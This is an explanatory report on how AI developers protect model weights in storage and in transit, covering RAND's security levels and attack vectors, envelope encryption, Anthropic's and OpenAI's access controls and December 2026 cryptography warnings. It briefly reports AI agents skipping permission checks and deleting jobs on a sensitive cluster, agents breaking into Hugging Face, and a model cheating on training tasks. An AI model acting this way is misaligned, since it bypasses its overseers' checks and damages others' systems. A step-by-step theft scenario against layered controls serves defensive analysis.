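# Security of frontier AI model weights in storage and in transit under voluntary commitments

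## What are model weights, and who might want to take them?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights. Training gives them their values: the model works through enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers again and again so that the model's predictions improve. When training ends, the developer saves the list to disk like any other file. Anyone who holds that file, knows how the numbers fit together and has suitable hardware can run the model. (Specialists separate weights from a smaller group of learned numbers, the biases. Writing on security generally uses "weights" for both.)

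Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Developers have also publicly promised to protect their weights, mostly through voluntary commitments, which no law requires. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It adds that most risk management in the field remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

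### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, attributes the file's value in *Securing AI Model Weights* to the data, algorithms, engineering and large amount of computing power that go into making it. Training two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, reportedly cost $78 million and nearly $200 million respectively. A current model probably costs much more, because the computing power used to train a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, has since grown roughly fivefold a year, according to a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

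A thief pays none of this. By RAND's account, a thief needs only two more things to turn a stolen file into a working model. One is the hardware to run it, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers connect. Architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers need to know it, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights with a stolen training method, which is worth little to somebody who lacks the chips, data and staff to use it. A thief can use a weight file at once, and can also fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes.

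A developer whose weights are stolen loses control over how people use the model. Customers normally reach a private model through an API, an online connection that carries requests to the developer's servers and returns answers. The developer can filter those requests, keep logs and close the account of somebody who asks for help with a weapon. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's computers, and it can't recall that copy. The NTIA, a US government agency that examined openly published weights, notes that local use limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse, and the same holds for stolen weights. A stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals.

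Resale is a less likely motive for stealing a model than it may seem. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post he says he wrote in haste, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by offering a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He makes an exception for a model that its developer has not yet released. If he is right, the thieves to worry about want to use the model privately, to study it or to deny a rival its lead, and they have little reason to reveal that they have it.

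### The size of the file

A weight file's size is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the storage each one takes. Two bytes per number is a common format. A model with one trillion parameters then takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Developers of private models rarely publish parameter counts, so this figure is an illustration, but it is the right order of magnitude. In 2024, RAND estimated that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow.

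Large weight files are harder to steal because moving two terabytes takes time and shows up in network traffic. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer would take about four and a half hours. A developer can slow it down with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the two-terabyte example file would take 200 days, and the developer might detect the theft in that time.

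*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies another advantage for the defender besides the size of the weights. (Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it.) A server that runs a language model does predictable work and sends out mostly text, so other traffic ought to stand out. But customers expect to make an extremely large number of calls to the model every day, and a thief can try to hide stolen data in that traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression also reduces the size advantage, because a smaller file takes less time to send out under the same limit. A fourfold reduction would cut the 200 days to 50.

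The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some considered caps on output an extremely useful tool that legitimate users would barely notice, while others considered them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Two terabytes also fit on a portable drive, so someone could carry that much data out without using the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* expressly excludes uploads through a developer's laptop and physical theft of the device that holds the model, and a cap on the data centre's outgoing traffic does nothing to prevent either.

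### Three states of data, and what encryption does

Security engineers distinguish three states of data because each needs its own protection. Weights are *at rest* while they are stored, for instance as a file on a server in the developer's data centre. They are *in transit* while they move between machines or sites, as when a developer copies a finished model from its training cluster to a data centre in another country. They are *in use* while a computer holds them in memory to run the model, for example to answer a customer's question.

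The same weights may be in all three states at once, in several places. RAND considers five environments that need protection: training, research on finished models, the developer's own internal use, public access through an API, and installation on the premises of a separate organisation that runs the model independently. Each environment tends to have its own copies of the weights, and a thief can obtain the weights by stealing any one copy.

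Encryption is the basic tool for protecting data at rest and in transit. It scrambles the data so that only someone with the right *key* can recover the original. The key is a secret number, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, which allows too many possible values for any computer to try them all. The scrambling procedure can be public because only the key needs to be secret. A thief who copies an encrypted weight file without its key gets two terabytes of unreadable data. Defenders must therefore guard the key, which is small enough to pass under any egress limit almost instantly. Weights encrypted this way must also be decrypted before the model can run, because the chips that multiply matrices need the actual numbers. The weights of a running model are therefore normally unencrypted in memory.

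### Copying a model without taking its weights

Bengio and colleagues define *distillation* as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". News reports sometimes treat it as a form of model theft, but it does not involve taking the weights. A company could send a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. It would still have to pay for that training run, and it would end up with a different model, which may well perform worse than the original.

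The defences also differ. Encrypting a weight file does not prevent distillation, which uses answers the developer intentionally sends to paying customers. Watching for suspicious patterns of questions and limiting how many one customer can ask both help. A report that somebody distilled a model is therefore not evidence of a failure to secure its weights. RAND still includes distillation among the threats it studies, because its scope covers mimicking the weights as well as copying them. It also includes *model extraction*, which means trying to work out a model's actual parameters from its responses.

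### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

The least capable attackers are opportunists, who probe many organisations for an easy opening and move on when they find none. Criminal groups are more patient, better funded and able to pick a target. An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier who could misuse legitimate access and may need no hacking skill. State intelligence services have large trained staffs, years to work and legal powers that no criminal has.

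RAND turned these types into a scale of five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five corresponding security levels. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching grade or below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
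| SL2 | Professional opportunist (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state service, standard operation (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state service, top-priority operation (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

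Budget is only part of the difference between OC3 and OC4 attackers. The OC4 budget is only ten times larger, but an OC4 attacker can also intercept communications infrastructure and act with a state's legal protection. Intelligence services also reuse their tools, so each additional operation costs them far less than building the capability did. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

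RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates on its scale because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. As a result, the threat model for SL2 leaves insiders out, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The definitions are also more hedged at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The scale rests largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously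 hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore have weaker support than the lower ones, even though state services are the attackers that matter most for the most capable models.

### Thirty-eight ways in

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts reported use that had never become public, or, for newer methods, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely. Four of the categories, containing 15 methods, are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. The code-running methods include exploiting zero-days,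 which are software flaws still unknown to those who could fix them.

Five methods are specific to AI, including distillation and extraction. The other 18 have more to do with people, buildings, suppliers and eavesdropping. They include bribery, extortion, placing a recruit inside the company, compromising a vendor, tapping a line and reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover.

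Some of these attacks do not require a state's resources. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. But it identifies eight of the 38 methods as probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. RAND's feasibility ratings also describe a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds is higher if many groups try. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state that acts in secret. Defending weights against the developer's own government, if it is willing to use force at home, is harder than the ratings imply.

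This breadth explains why a security level describes a whole organisation's defence of its weights. RAND defines the levels for "a system", but its measures extend to staff vetting, office doors, suppliers and the standing of the security team, and each level includes everything below it. Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer might encrypt its main weight file well and still lose the model through a second copy on a research server, or through a disgruntled engineer who has the key. RAND lists best-effort encryption of the weights at SL1, the lowest level, which is meant to stop amateur attackers, so a developer that says "our weights are encrypted" could be at any level.

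## How are weights protected while they are stored?

A developer that encrypts its weight file also has to protect the key, because an intruder who can copy the file can also copy a key left on the same server. Commercial data centres commonly encrypt the key with a second key that never leaves a protected device, an arrangement called *envelope encryption*.

### Two layers of keys

For each weight file, the developer's software generates a *data key*, a random 256-bit number that encrypts only that file. A *master key* then encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts small pieces of data internally and has no function for exporting the master key in readable form. Large cloud providers rent out these modules as part of a key management service.

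Write W for the weights, K for the data key and M for the master key, and let E_K(W) mean "W encrypted with K". The storage system holds two items side by side:

- E_K(W), the encrypted weights, which take up two terabytes in the earlier example
- E_M(K), the encrypted data key, which takes up well under a kilobyte

Reading W requires K, and only the hardware module can turn E_M(K) back into K. A server that needs to run the model therefore goes through these steps:

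1. The server reads both items from storage.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the key management service, together with proof of its own identity.
3. The service checks a policy that names the people and programs allowed to use this master key. For a very sensitive file, the developer can also require a person to approve the request.
4. If the request passes, the hardware module decrypts the data key and the service returns it over an encrypted connection.
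5. The service logs who asked, when, for which key and with what result.
6. The server decrypts the weights into memory and erases its copy of the data key.

Using two layers of keys is more complex than keeping a single key inside the module, but the module, which is slow, then has to process only the 32-byte data key instead of all two terabytes. The developer can also replace the master key by re-encrypting those 32 bytes, without rewriting the whole file. If the developer disables the master key, every encrypted copy of the file immediately becomes unreadable, including stolen copies, unless the thief already has the data key or the decrypted weights.

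Envelope encryption protects well against disk theft. Someone who takes a drive from a rack, or buys a discarded one that the data centre failed to destroy, gets the encrypted weights E_K(W) and perhaps the encrypted key E_M(K), but cannot ask the hardware module to decrypt the key.

Encryption may not protect weights if an engineer mistakenly makes a storage bucket (a container for files in the cloud) public. Under the simplest cloud settings, the storage service automatically decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it, so anyone can download readable files from a public bucket. If the developer controls the master key separately, a stranger's download fails because the stranger has permission to read the bucket but not to use the key.

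Encryption does not protect weights from a person or program authorized to decrypt them. The key management service cannot distinguish an engineer's request from one made by somebody who has taken over her account, and it does not control what a server does with the weights after step 6. An attacker who gains the right to edit the policy in step 3 can add himself to it. An encrypted file is therefore only as secure as the rules about who may decrypt it and the means of enforcing them.

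### Anthropic's ten controls

Most of what Anthropic has published about how it secures weights covers those rules. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls that protect the weights of models under its ASL-3 protections. The company has applied these protections, which include weight security, to its more capable models since May 2025. The table regroups the ten controls by the failure each mainly addresses.

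| Failure | Control | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A thief obtains an employee's login | Hardware security keys | Employees log in with a physical device that works only with the genuine site |
| | Device authorisation | Only company-managed devices that Anthropic has approved can log in to systems containing weights |
| | Network source policies | Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials |
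| | Hourly re-authentication | Cloud accounts with high privileges must log in again every hour |
| Malicious software reaches an employee's device | Software allowlisting | The device runs only programs that the company has approved in advance |
| One account or person can reach the weights alone | Two-party approval | A second employee must approve a request for access |
| Someone saves weights in the wrong place | Storage-location restrictions | The cloud system refuses to write weights outside the company's security perimeter |
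| An intruder gets in and looks for a way to the weights and out again | Network segmentation | Barriers separate more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones |
| | Central monitoring | Software collects logs from across the company and flags unusual patterns |
| | Egress limits | The network caps the rate at which data can leave |

Hardware security keys are stronger than codes sent by text message. An employee can be fooled into typing a code into a fake login page, and the thief then types it into the real one. A hardware key signs a random challenge together with the address of the site that asked for it. If the employee is on a fake page, the signature carries the fake address and the real site rejects it.

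In its 2025 report on activating the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described two-party approval in more detail. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The security team also has less to watch, because fewer accounts can reach the weights at any given moment.

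The weak point of this control is that the second person may not read requests closely. The February report offers some evidence from a different kind of approval. Anthropic's employees often have to approve commands before its coding tool, Claude Code, can run them on their computers. Anthropic says this review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer and get more scrutiny, but nearly all of them are also honest, so a colleague who has approved many may become less careful too.

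Two-party approval also offers less protection against insiders than its name implies. The ASL-3 protections do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access to them. This definition covers anyone who can use the approval procedure. The control may well deter such people, since they would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic's stated reason for it is only to prevent a thief who compromises a single account from getting the weights.

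The ten controls in the February list, which covers only "notable" controls, do not include encryption. Anthropic lists encryption among its network security measures in the 2025 report but doesn't describe how it manages the keys. Given its security certifications, Anthropic probably encrypts stored weights. Still, a reader can't tell from either document whether it holds its master keys separately from the storage service, which determines what happens if someone exposes a storage bucket.

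The ten controls also do little against physical theft from a data centre, although Anthropic lists physical attacks among the six types it plans for. The 2025 report describes layered office security and procedures for destroying old storage media, which partly fill this gap.

### Programs that can decrypt

The approval procedure covers employees, but some programs need standing permission to decrypt the weights, because a server that crashes has to reload the model without waiting for two people to approve it. An attacker who takes over such a program, or secretly changes its code, can decrypt the weights without approval.

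Developers can help protect stored weights by controlling changes to code. In October 2024, on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (its main safety policy, which dates from 2023), Anthropic said it planned to combine multi-party authorisation with compulsory review of production code to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". By its 2025 report, for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, the company had extra reviews for some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change and named teams responsible for critical code. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

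AI agents make the problem harder because they act with permissions that an employee has given them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, describes a 2026 incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to launch further agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor those agents, and it found out only because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that this was an accident, and nothing in the account indicates that the agents accessed weights. The incident does show that central monitoring did not fully cover an area that Anthropic considered sensitive. The company has since added controls that would very likely block the permission bypass, but its offline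 monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use on such clusters.

### What changed by August 2026

According to rud.is, the August edition of Anthropic's Risk Report has the same ten controls as the February edition, though Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them. The protections are also meant to stop the same attackers as before. State attackers with new chains of zero-day exploits remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop them. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) objects to this in *Anthropic Risk Report* because he thinks the theft of one unreleased model discussed in Anthropic's report would be extremely bad.

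The August edition adds three reasons to expect protecting the weights to get harder. New computing capacity is coming online at several providers whose security is uneven. Attackers are improving faster than defences mature, because the models they use are improving quickly. And as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or imitate through the official service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

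In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. As part of the effort, it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

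Of the changes Anthropic reports, cutting the number of accounts with standing access probably does the most to protect stored weights, because a thief who uses one of these accounts can skip the approval procedure. But Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or how many remain. In 2024 it planned to *remove* persistent high-privilege access to weights, and in 2026 it reported *reducing* standing access to a broader group of systems. Although the two statements differ in scope, they suggest that the original plan was still incomplete after nearly two years.

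### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a similar procedure, in which an internal service named AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers that a policy specifies. It says that access to storage holding weights in the research environment requires approval from more than one party and expires after a set time. Maginative's article on the post, *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, adds that OpenAI protects unreleased weights with private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic and undisclosed detection measures. The article also says that OpenAI stores credentials and other secrets in key management services.

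The two companies agree that no employee should be able to open the weight storage alone and that permission to open it should expire. Anthropic's list gives more detail about which devices and networks a request may come from.

OpenAI has tightened its research environments since its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored a more limited way to execute code. These restrictions were meant to contain the models. They are relevant to stored weights only indirectly, because a model that can run code inside a research cluster might gain access to the storage.

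### Measures that are still plans

Some of the most ambitious measures are not yet in place. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed keeping weights encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, the specialised chip that runs the model. In the six steps above, the server decrypts the file, so an intruder who controls the server can read the weights. Under OpenAI's proposal, the storage system and the server would handle only encrypted data. This was one of six proposed measures, which also included stronger data centre security and audits designed for AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported that OpenAI was "working to implement" the six measures.

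Anthropic's October 2024 list was also a set of plans, which the company called non-binding, though it said many of the measures already existed. One measure was to give researchers tools that let them work with a model without direct access to its weights, so that fewer people would need to decrypt them. Another was to plant fake weight files as decoys. No honest employee has a reason to open one, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. By 2025, Anthropic reported using decoys but did not say whether they included fake weights.

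In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. These would harden its systems against attempts to compromise the weights. In October 2026 it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building data centres of its own. A company that rents all its computers relies on the data centre's owner to prevent the theft of disks, but a company with its own building has to do that itself.

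A security measure that is in place may still have gaps. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Most large organisations have such exceptions, often because an old system can't support a new rule, and attackers will look for them.

### Keeping track of the copies

The controls described so far protect only the weights that the developer knows about. RAND's list of attack methods includes finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, and developers have many chances to lose track of copies during training alone.

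During training, software regularly saves the current weights as a *checkpoint*, so that a hardware fault does not destroy months of work. Developers also use checkpoints to undo mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to cheat on its tasks, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the cheating. This requires keeping old checkpoints. If a developer saved a hypothetical two-terabyte model every three hours, it would have 24 copies, or 48 terabytes, after three days. Real checkpoints are larger than the model itself because they also include numbers that the training algorithm needs. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

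Backups add further copies. They are meant to survive accidental deletion, so they are kept in separate places and often outlive the project. An old backup may also still have the access rules from when it was made. OpenAI's frontier governance framework lists the storage of a model, alongside its development, use and deployment, as a possible source of severe harm, so even an unused model counts as a risk.

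Serving a model from a cloud provider's data centre normally means keeping a copy of the weights there. In February 2026, customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as directly from Anthropic. Versions of Claude for national security customers ran in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, approval for access to model deployments, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. But the partner's staff operate those controls, so Anthropic has to rely on contracts and audits to know that they work.

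A developer therefore needs an inventory that records, for each copy, the model, its location, which master key protects it, the people and programs allowed to decrypt it, and its deletion date. The inventory that Anthropic published in February instead groups models into categories, such as major commercial models, legacy models and models for internal use only, and describes how people use them. It does not count copies, and a public list of their locations would help thieves. Anthropic may well keep a fuller inventory internally.

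Envelope encryption makes it easier to maintain an inventory of weight copies, because the key service logs every attempt to open an encrypted copy. If an engineer decrypts the weights for an experiment and saves the result, however, the log will not show later uses of that unencrypted file. Storage-location restrictions can keep the file inside the company's perimeter, but the company can find it only by searching the storage itself.

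### A stolen login, step by step

Suppose a developer uses envelope encryption and all ten of Anthropic's controls, and a thief wants its newest model. The thief emails one of its researchers a link to a copy of the company's login page, and she types in her password. The thief now has the password, but logging in also requires a signature from her hardware key. The fake page can't obtain a valid one, so an ordinary criminal would probably give up.

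A better-prepared thief tries to steal an employee's *session token* instead of her password. The token is a small piece of data that her browser keeps so that she doesn't have to log in for every page. To get it, he needs to run malicious software on her laptop, which the allowlist should block, though he may get around that by exploiting a flaw in an approved program. If he then tries the token on his own computer, device authorisation should stop him because the company has never approved that machine, and network source policies should stop him because he is connecting from an unapproved location.

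A thief who remotely controls an authorized user's laptop sends requests from an approved device on an approved network, so device and network checks no longer stop him. Controls that seem separate can fail together in this way. If three controls each failed one time in ten, independently, a thief would get past all of them once in a thousand attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if one event defeats all three, his chance of success is the chance of that event, which could be one in ten.

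Hourly re-authentication limits an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop, but he can wait for her to touch her hardware key during her normal work and then use the fresh session. To reach the weights, he must also submit a request with a justification, get her to touch the key again, and persuade a second employee to approve the request. The approval is probably the hardest step, because he does not control the second employee's laptop and that employee might ask the researcher about the request. If her account has standing access, however, he does not need approval.

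Once the researcher has approval, encryption no longer protects the file from him. The key management service receives a valid request from an authorised account, returns the data key and logs his name. He still has to get two terabytes out. Storage-location restrictions should prevent him from copying the weights to his own cloud account, segmentation should narrow his routes out, and an egress limit should slow the transfer until someone notices the traffic. The security team can then cut off his access. Disabling the master key would not protect any weights he has already taken, because he took them decrypted.

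It is hard for outsiders to judge how soon a security team would notice a theft. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several Anthropic models. According to rud.is, Mythos Preview was reachable this way for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could send requests to the models but could not access the weights, and Anthropic presumably watches its weight storage more closely than a supplier's platform. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could take 140 gigabytes in two weeks, or 7% of the example file.

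## How are weights protected while they are being moved?

Egress limits are meant to stop terabytes of data from leaving a protected network, so a developer has to make an exception to them when it sends weights to another site. A thief can exploit that exception to send out a second copy. A thief can also record the encrypted file in transit, without breaking into either site, and hope to decrypt it later.

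### Where the weights go

The most routine transfer is of a finished model from the cluster that trained it to the clusters that serve customers, which may be in the same building or on another continent. Weights also move during training. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips runs the model to produce answers while another adjusts the weights based on how good the answers were, so software has to keep copying the updated weights from the second group to the first. These copies usually stay inside one data centre, where engineers may leave the traffic unencrypted to keep it fast.

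Developers also send weights to cloud partners. In February, Anthropic had three major commercial models on each of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms, making nine combinations of model and partner. That count excludes older models and the several regions where a partner may run each model. Some deliveries may stay within the partner's network, because a developer that trains on rented computers may already have the weights in that partner's data centre.

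Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, has to be moved into Amazon's classified clouds. Governments keep classified networks separate from the internet, so a file normally has to enter through a tightly guarded link or on a physical drive. A developer may also install a model on a customer's own premises, one of RAND's five environments, and a drive may be the simplest way to deliver it there too.

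### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a developer sends its two-terabyte model to a partner's data centre over a network. The steps below are standard engineering practice, not one company's documented procedure.

1. The developer encrypts the file with a data key, as it does for storage. It then computes a *hash* of the encrypted file, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if anyone changes a single bit, and signs the hash with a private key that only the developer holds.
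2. The two servers prove their identities. Each presents a certificate, in which an authority that both sides trust vouches for the server's public key, and signs some fresh data with the matching private key.
3. The servers agree on a *session key*, a secret number that they use for this connection only.
4. The sending server encrypts the traffic with the session key and transmits it.
5. The receiving server computes the hash again and checks the developer's signature. If either check fails, it rejects the file.
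6. A key management service releases the data key, but only to a machine that the developer has approved. The machine may have to prove which software it is running, a check called attestation.
7. Both sides delete temporary copies, and the developer adds the new copy to its inventory.

The file travels under two layers of encryption, one from the data key and one from the session key. The session layer ends when the file arrives, but the data-key layer remains, so a technician who copies the file from the partner's disk before step 6 gets only encrypted data. According to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended a similar separation that year, advising organisations to encrypt model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module until somebody needs them.

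The hash and signature protect against tampering rather than theft. An attacker who swapped the file for an altered one might give the partner's customers a model with hidden behaviour. A hash alone would not prevent this, because the attacker could replace it too, but signing the new hash requires the developer's private key. The signature proves only that the file is the one the developer signed, so if an insider altered the model before step 1, every later check would pass.

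Step 7 is easy to neglect because the transfer works without it. Large transfers often go through a temporary storage area, and a job that fails halfway can leave most of a model there. This does little harm if the leftover is still encrypted and the data key is safe, but a decrypted leftover is another forgotten copy that a thief could find.

When the file travels on a drive, the developer can send the key separately, so that someone who steals the drive in transit cannot read the file. The partner still checks the hash and signature on arrival. Couriers and tamper-evident cases add some protection, mainly by revealing that someone has interfered with the delivery.

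### How two servers agree on a secret in public

Step 3 is the part of the transfer most relevant to the warnings of December 2026. The servers need to agree on a shared secret but may have only a public line to do it over. A common solution is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which works like this with very small numbers.

Both servers start from two public numbers, 23 and 5. The developer's server picks a secret, 7, computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 17. The partner's server picks 3, computes 5³ = 125 and gets a remainder of 10. The servers send each other these remainders. The developer's server then computes 10⁷ and the partner's computes 17³. Both results leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, so 14 is the shared secret.

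An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 17 and 10. To get 14, he needs one of the two secret exponents, which he can find by trying them all because the numbers are so small. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related method based on elliptic curves, and no publicly known technique lets an ordinary computer recover the secret in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could do so. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA document warning that such a machine would undermine the widely used methods for both key exchange and digital signatures.

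The session key then goes into a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The usual choice is AES, which scrambles data in 16-byte blocks and does not depend on the mathematics in the example above.

### Who guards the copy after it arrives

Once a cloud partner has the weights, the developer's public promise to protect them still applies, but keeping it depends partly on people the developer does not employ.

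If the partner holds the master key, it can reload the model after a crash without asking anyone, but the developer has to trust the partner's rules about who may decrypt. If the developer holds the key, each reload requires a response from the developer's key service. The developer can then cut off a partner that suffers a breach, but a fault in the key service could take the model offline.

Ordinary customers of these platforms never receive the weights file. A cloud provider may also want to keep the model's developer out of the machines that hold the weights, because those machines process customers' private data. The developer would then be unable to inspect how its own weights are stored.

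Anthropic can see even less of what happens in classified networks. Every Claude Gov user must hold at least a Secret clearance and work from an accredited network, but Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor how they used the models. The network's operator presumably watches for intruders, but Anthropic would probably learn of a theft of the weights only if the government or Amazon told it. Most of RAND's analysis also leaves out the threat from a developer's own government, which has more power over a copy in a classified network than over one in a commercial data centre.

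When a model runs on a customer's own premises, the customer's administrators physically control the machines, and no cloud company limits their access to the model. The developer can choose a trustworthy customer and set strict contract terms, but any technical protection has to come from the hardware that runs the model.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency cited new findings from AI companies, shared with the government, that affect the security of some current cryptography.

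The NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they did not identify the affected systems, and they expect criminals and hostile states to gain access to similarly capable AI.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so replacing one faulty program would not remove them. They add that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies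 had expected to move their own systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

According to the joint statement, the undisclosed weaknesses have nothing to do with the papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November, the same week as this announcement. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind two of the NIST post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) incorrectly presented the NSA's advisory as following from Anthropic's papers.

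The lattice papers complicate migration planning, however, because they bear on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the methods the NSA wants people to adopt. Anthropic reported no practical way to break them but said it was somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, an independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards. The panel recommended continuing to migrate and using the standards' strongest settings.

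### Which part of a transfer is exposed

Neither the government nor the companies have named the weak methods, so outsiders have to infer them from the remedy, post-quantum migration. This migration mainly replaces the methods for agreeing on keys and for signing. Stern's March slides (2026) set out the NSA's approved post-quantum suite, which the agency restated in its December advisory. The suite keeps AES-256 and the established SHA-384 and SHA-512 hash functions, so moving to it would not help if the discoveries had seriously weakened AES-256. The weaknesses are therefore probably in key agreement, signatures or both.

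| Job in the transfer | Common method | The NSA's post-quantum choice | What an attacker gains by breaking the common method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the session key | Elliptic-curve or ordinary Diffie–Hellman | ML-KEM-1024 | He can remove the session layer from transfers he recorded earlier |
| Proving identity and signing the file | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | ML-DSA-87 | He can impersonate a server or pass off an altered file from then on |
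| Encrypting the weights | AES-256 | AES-256 | He can read the weights directly |
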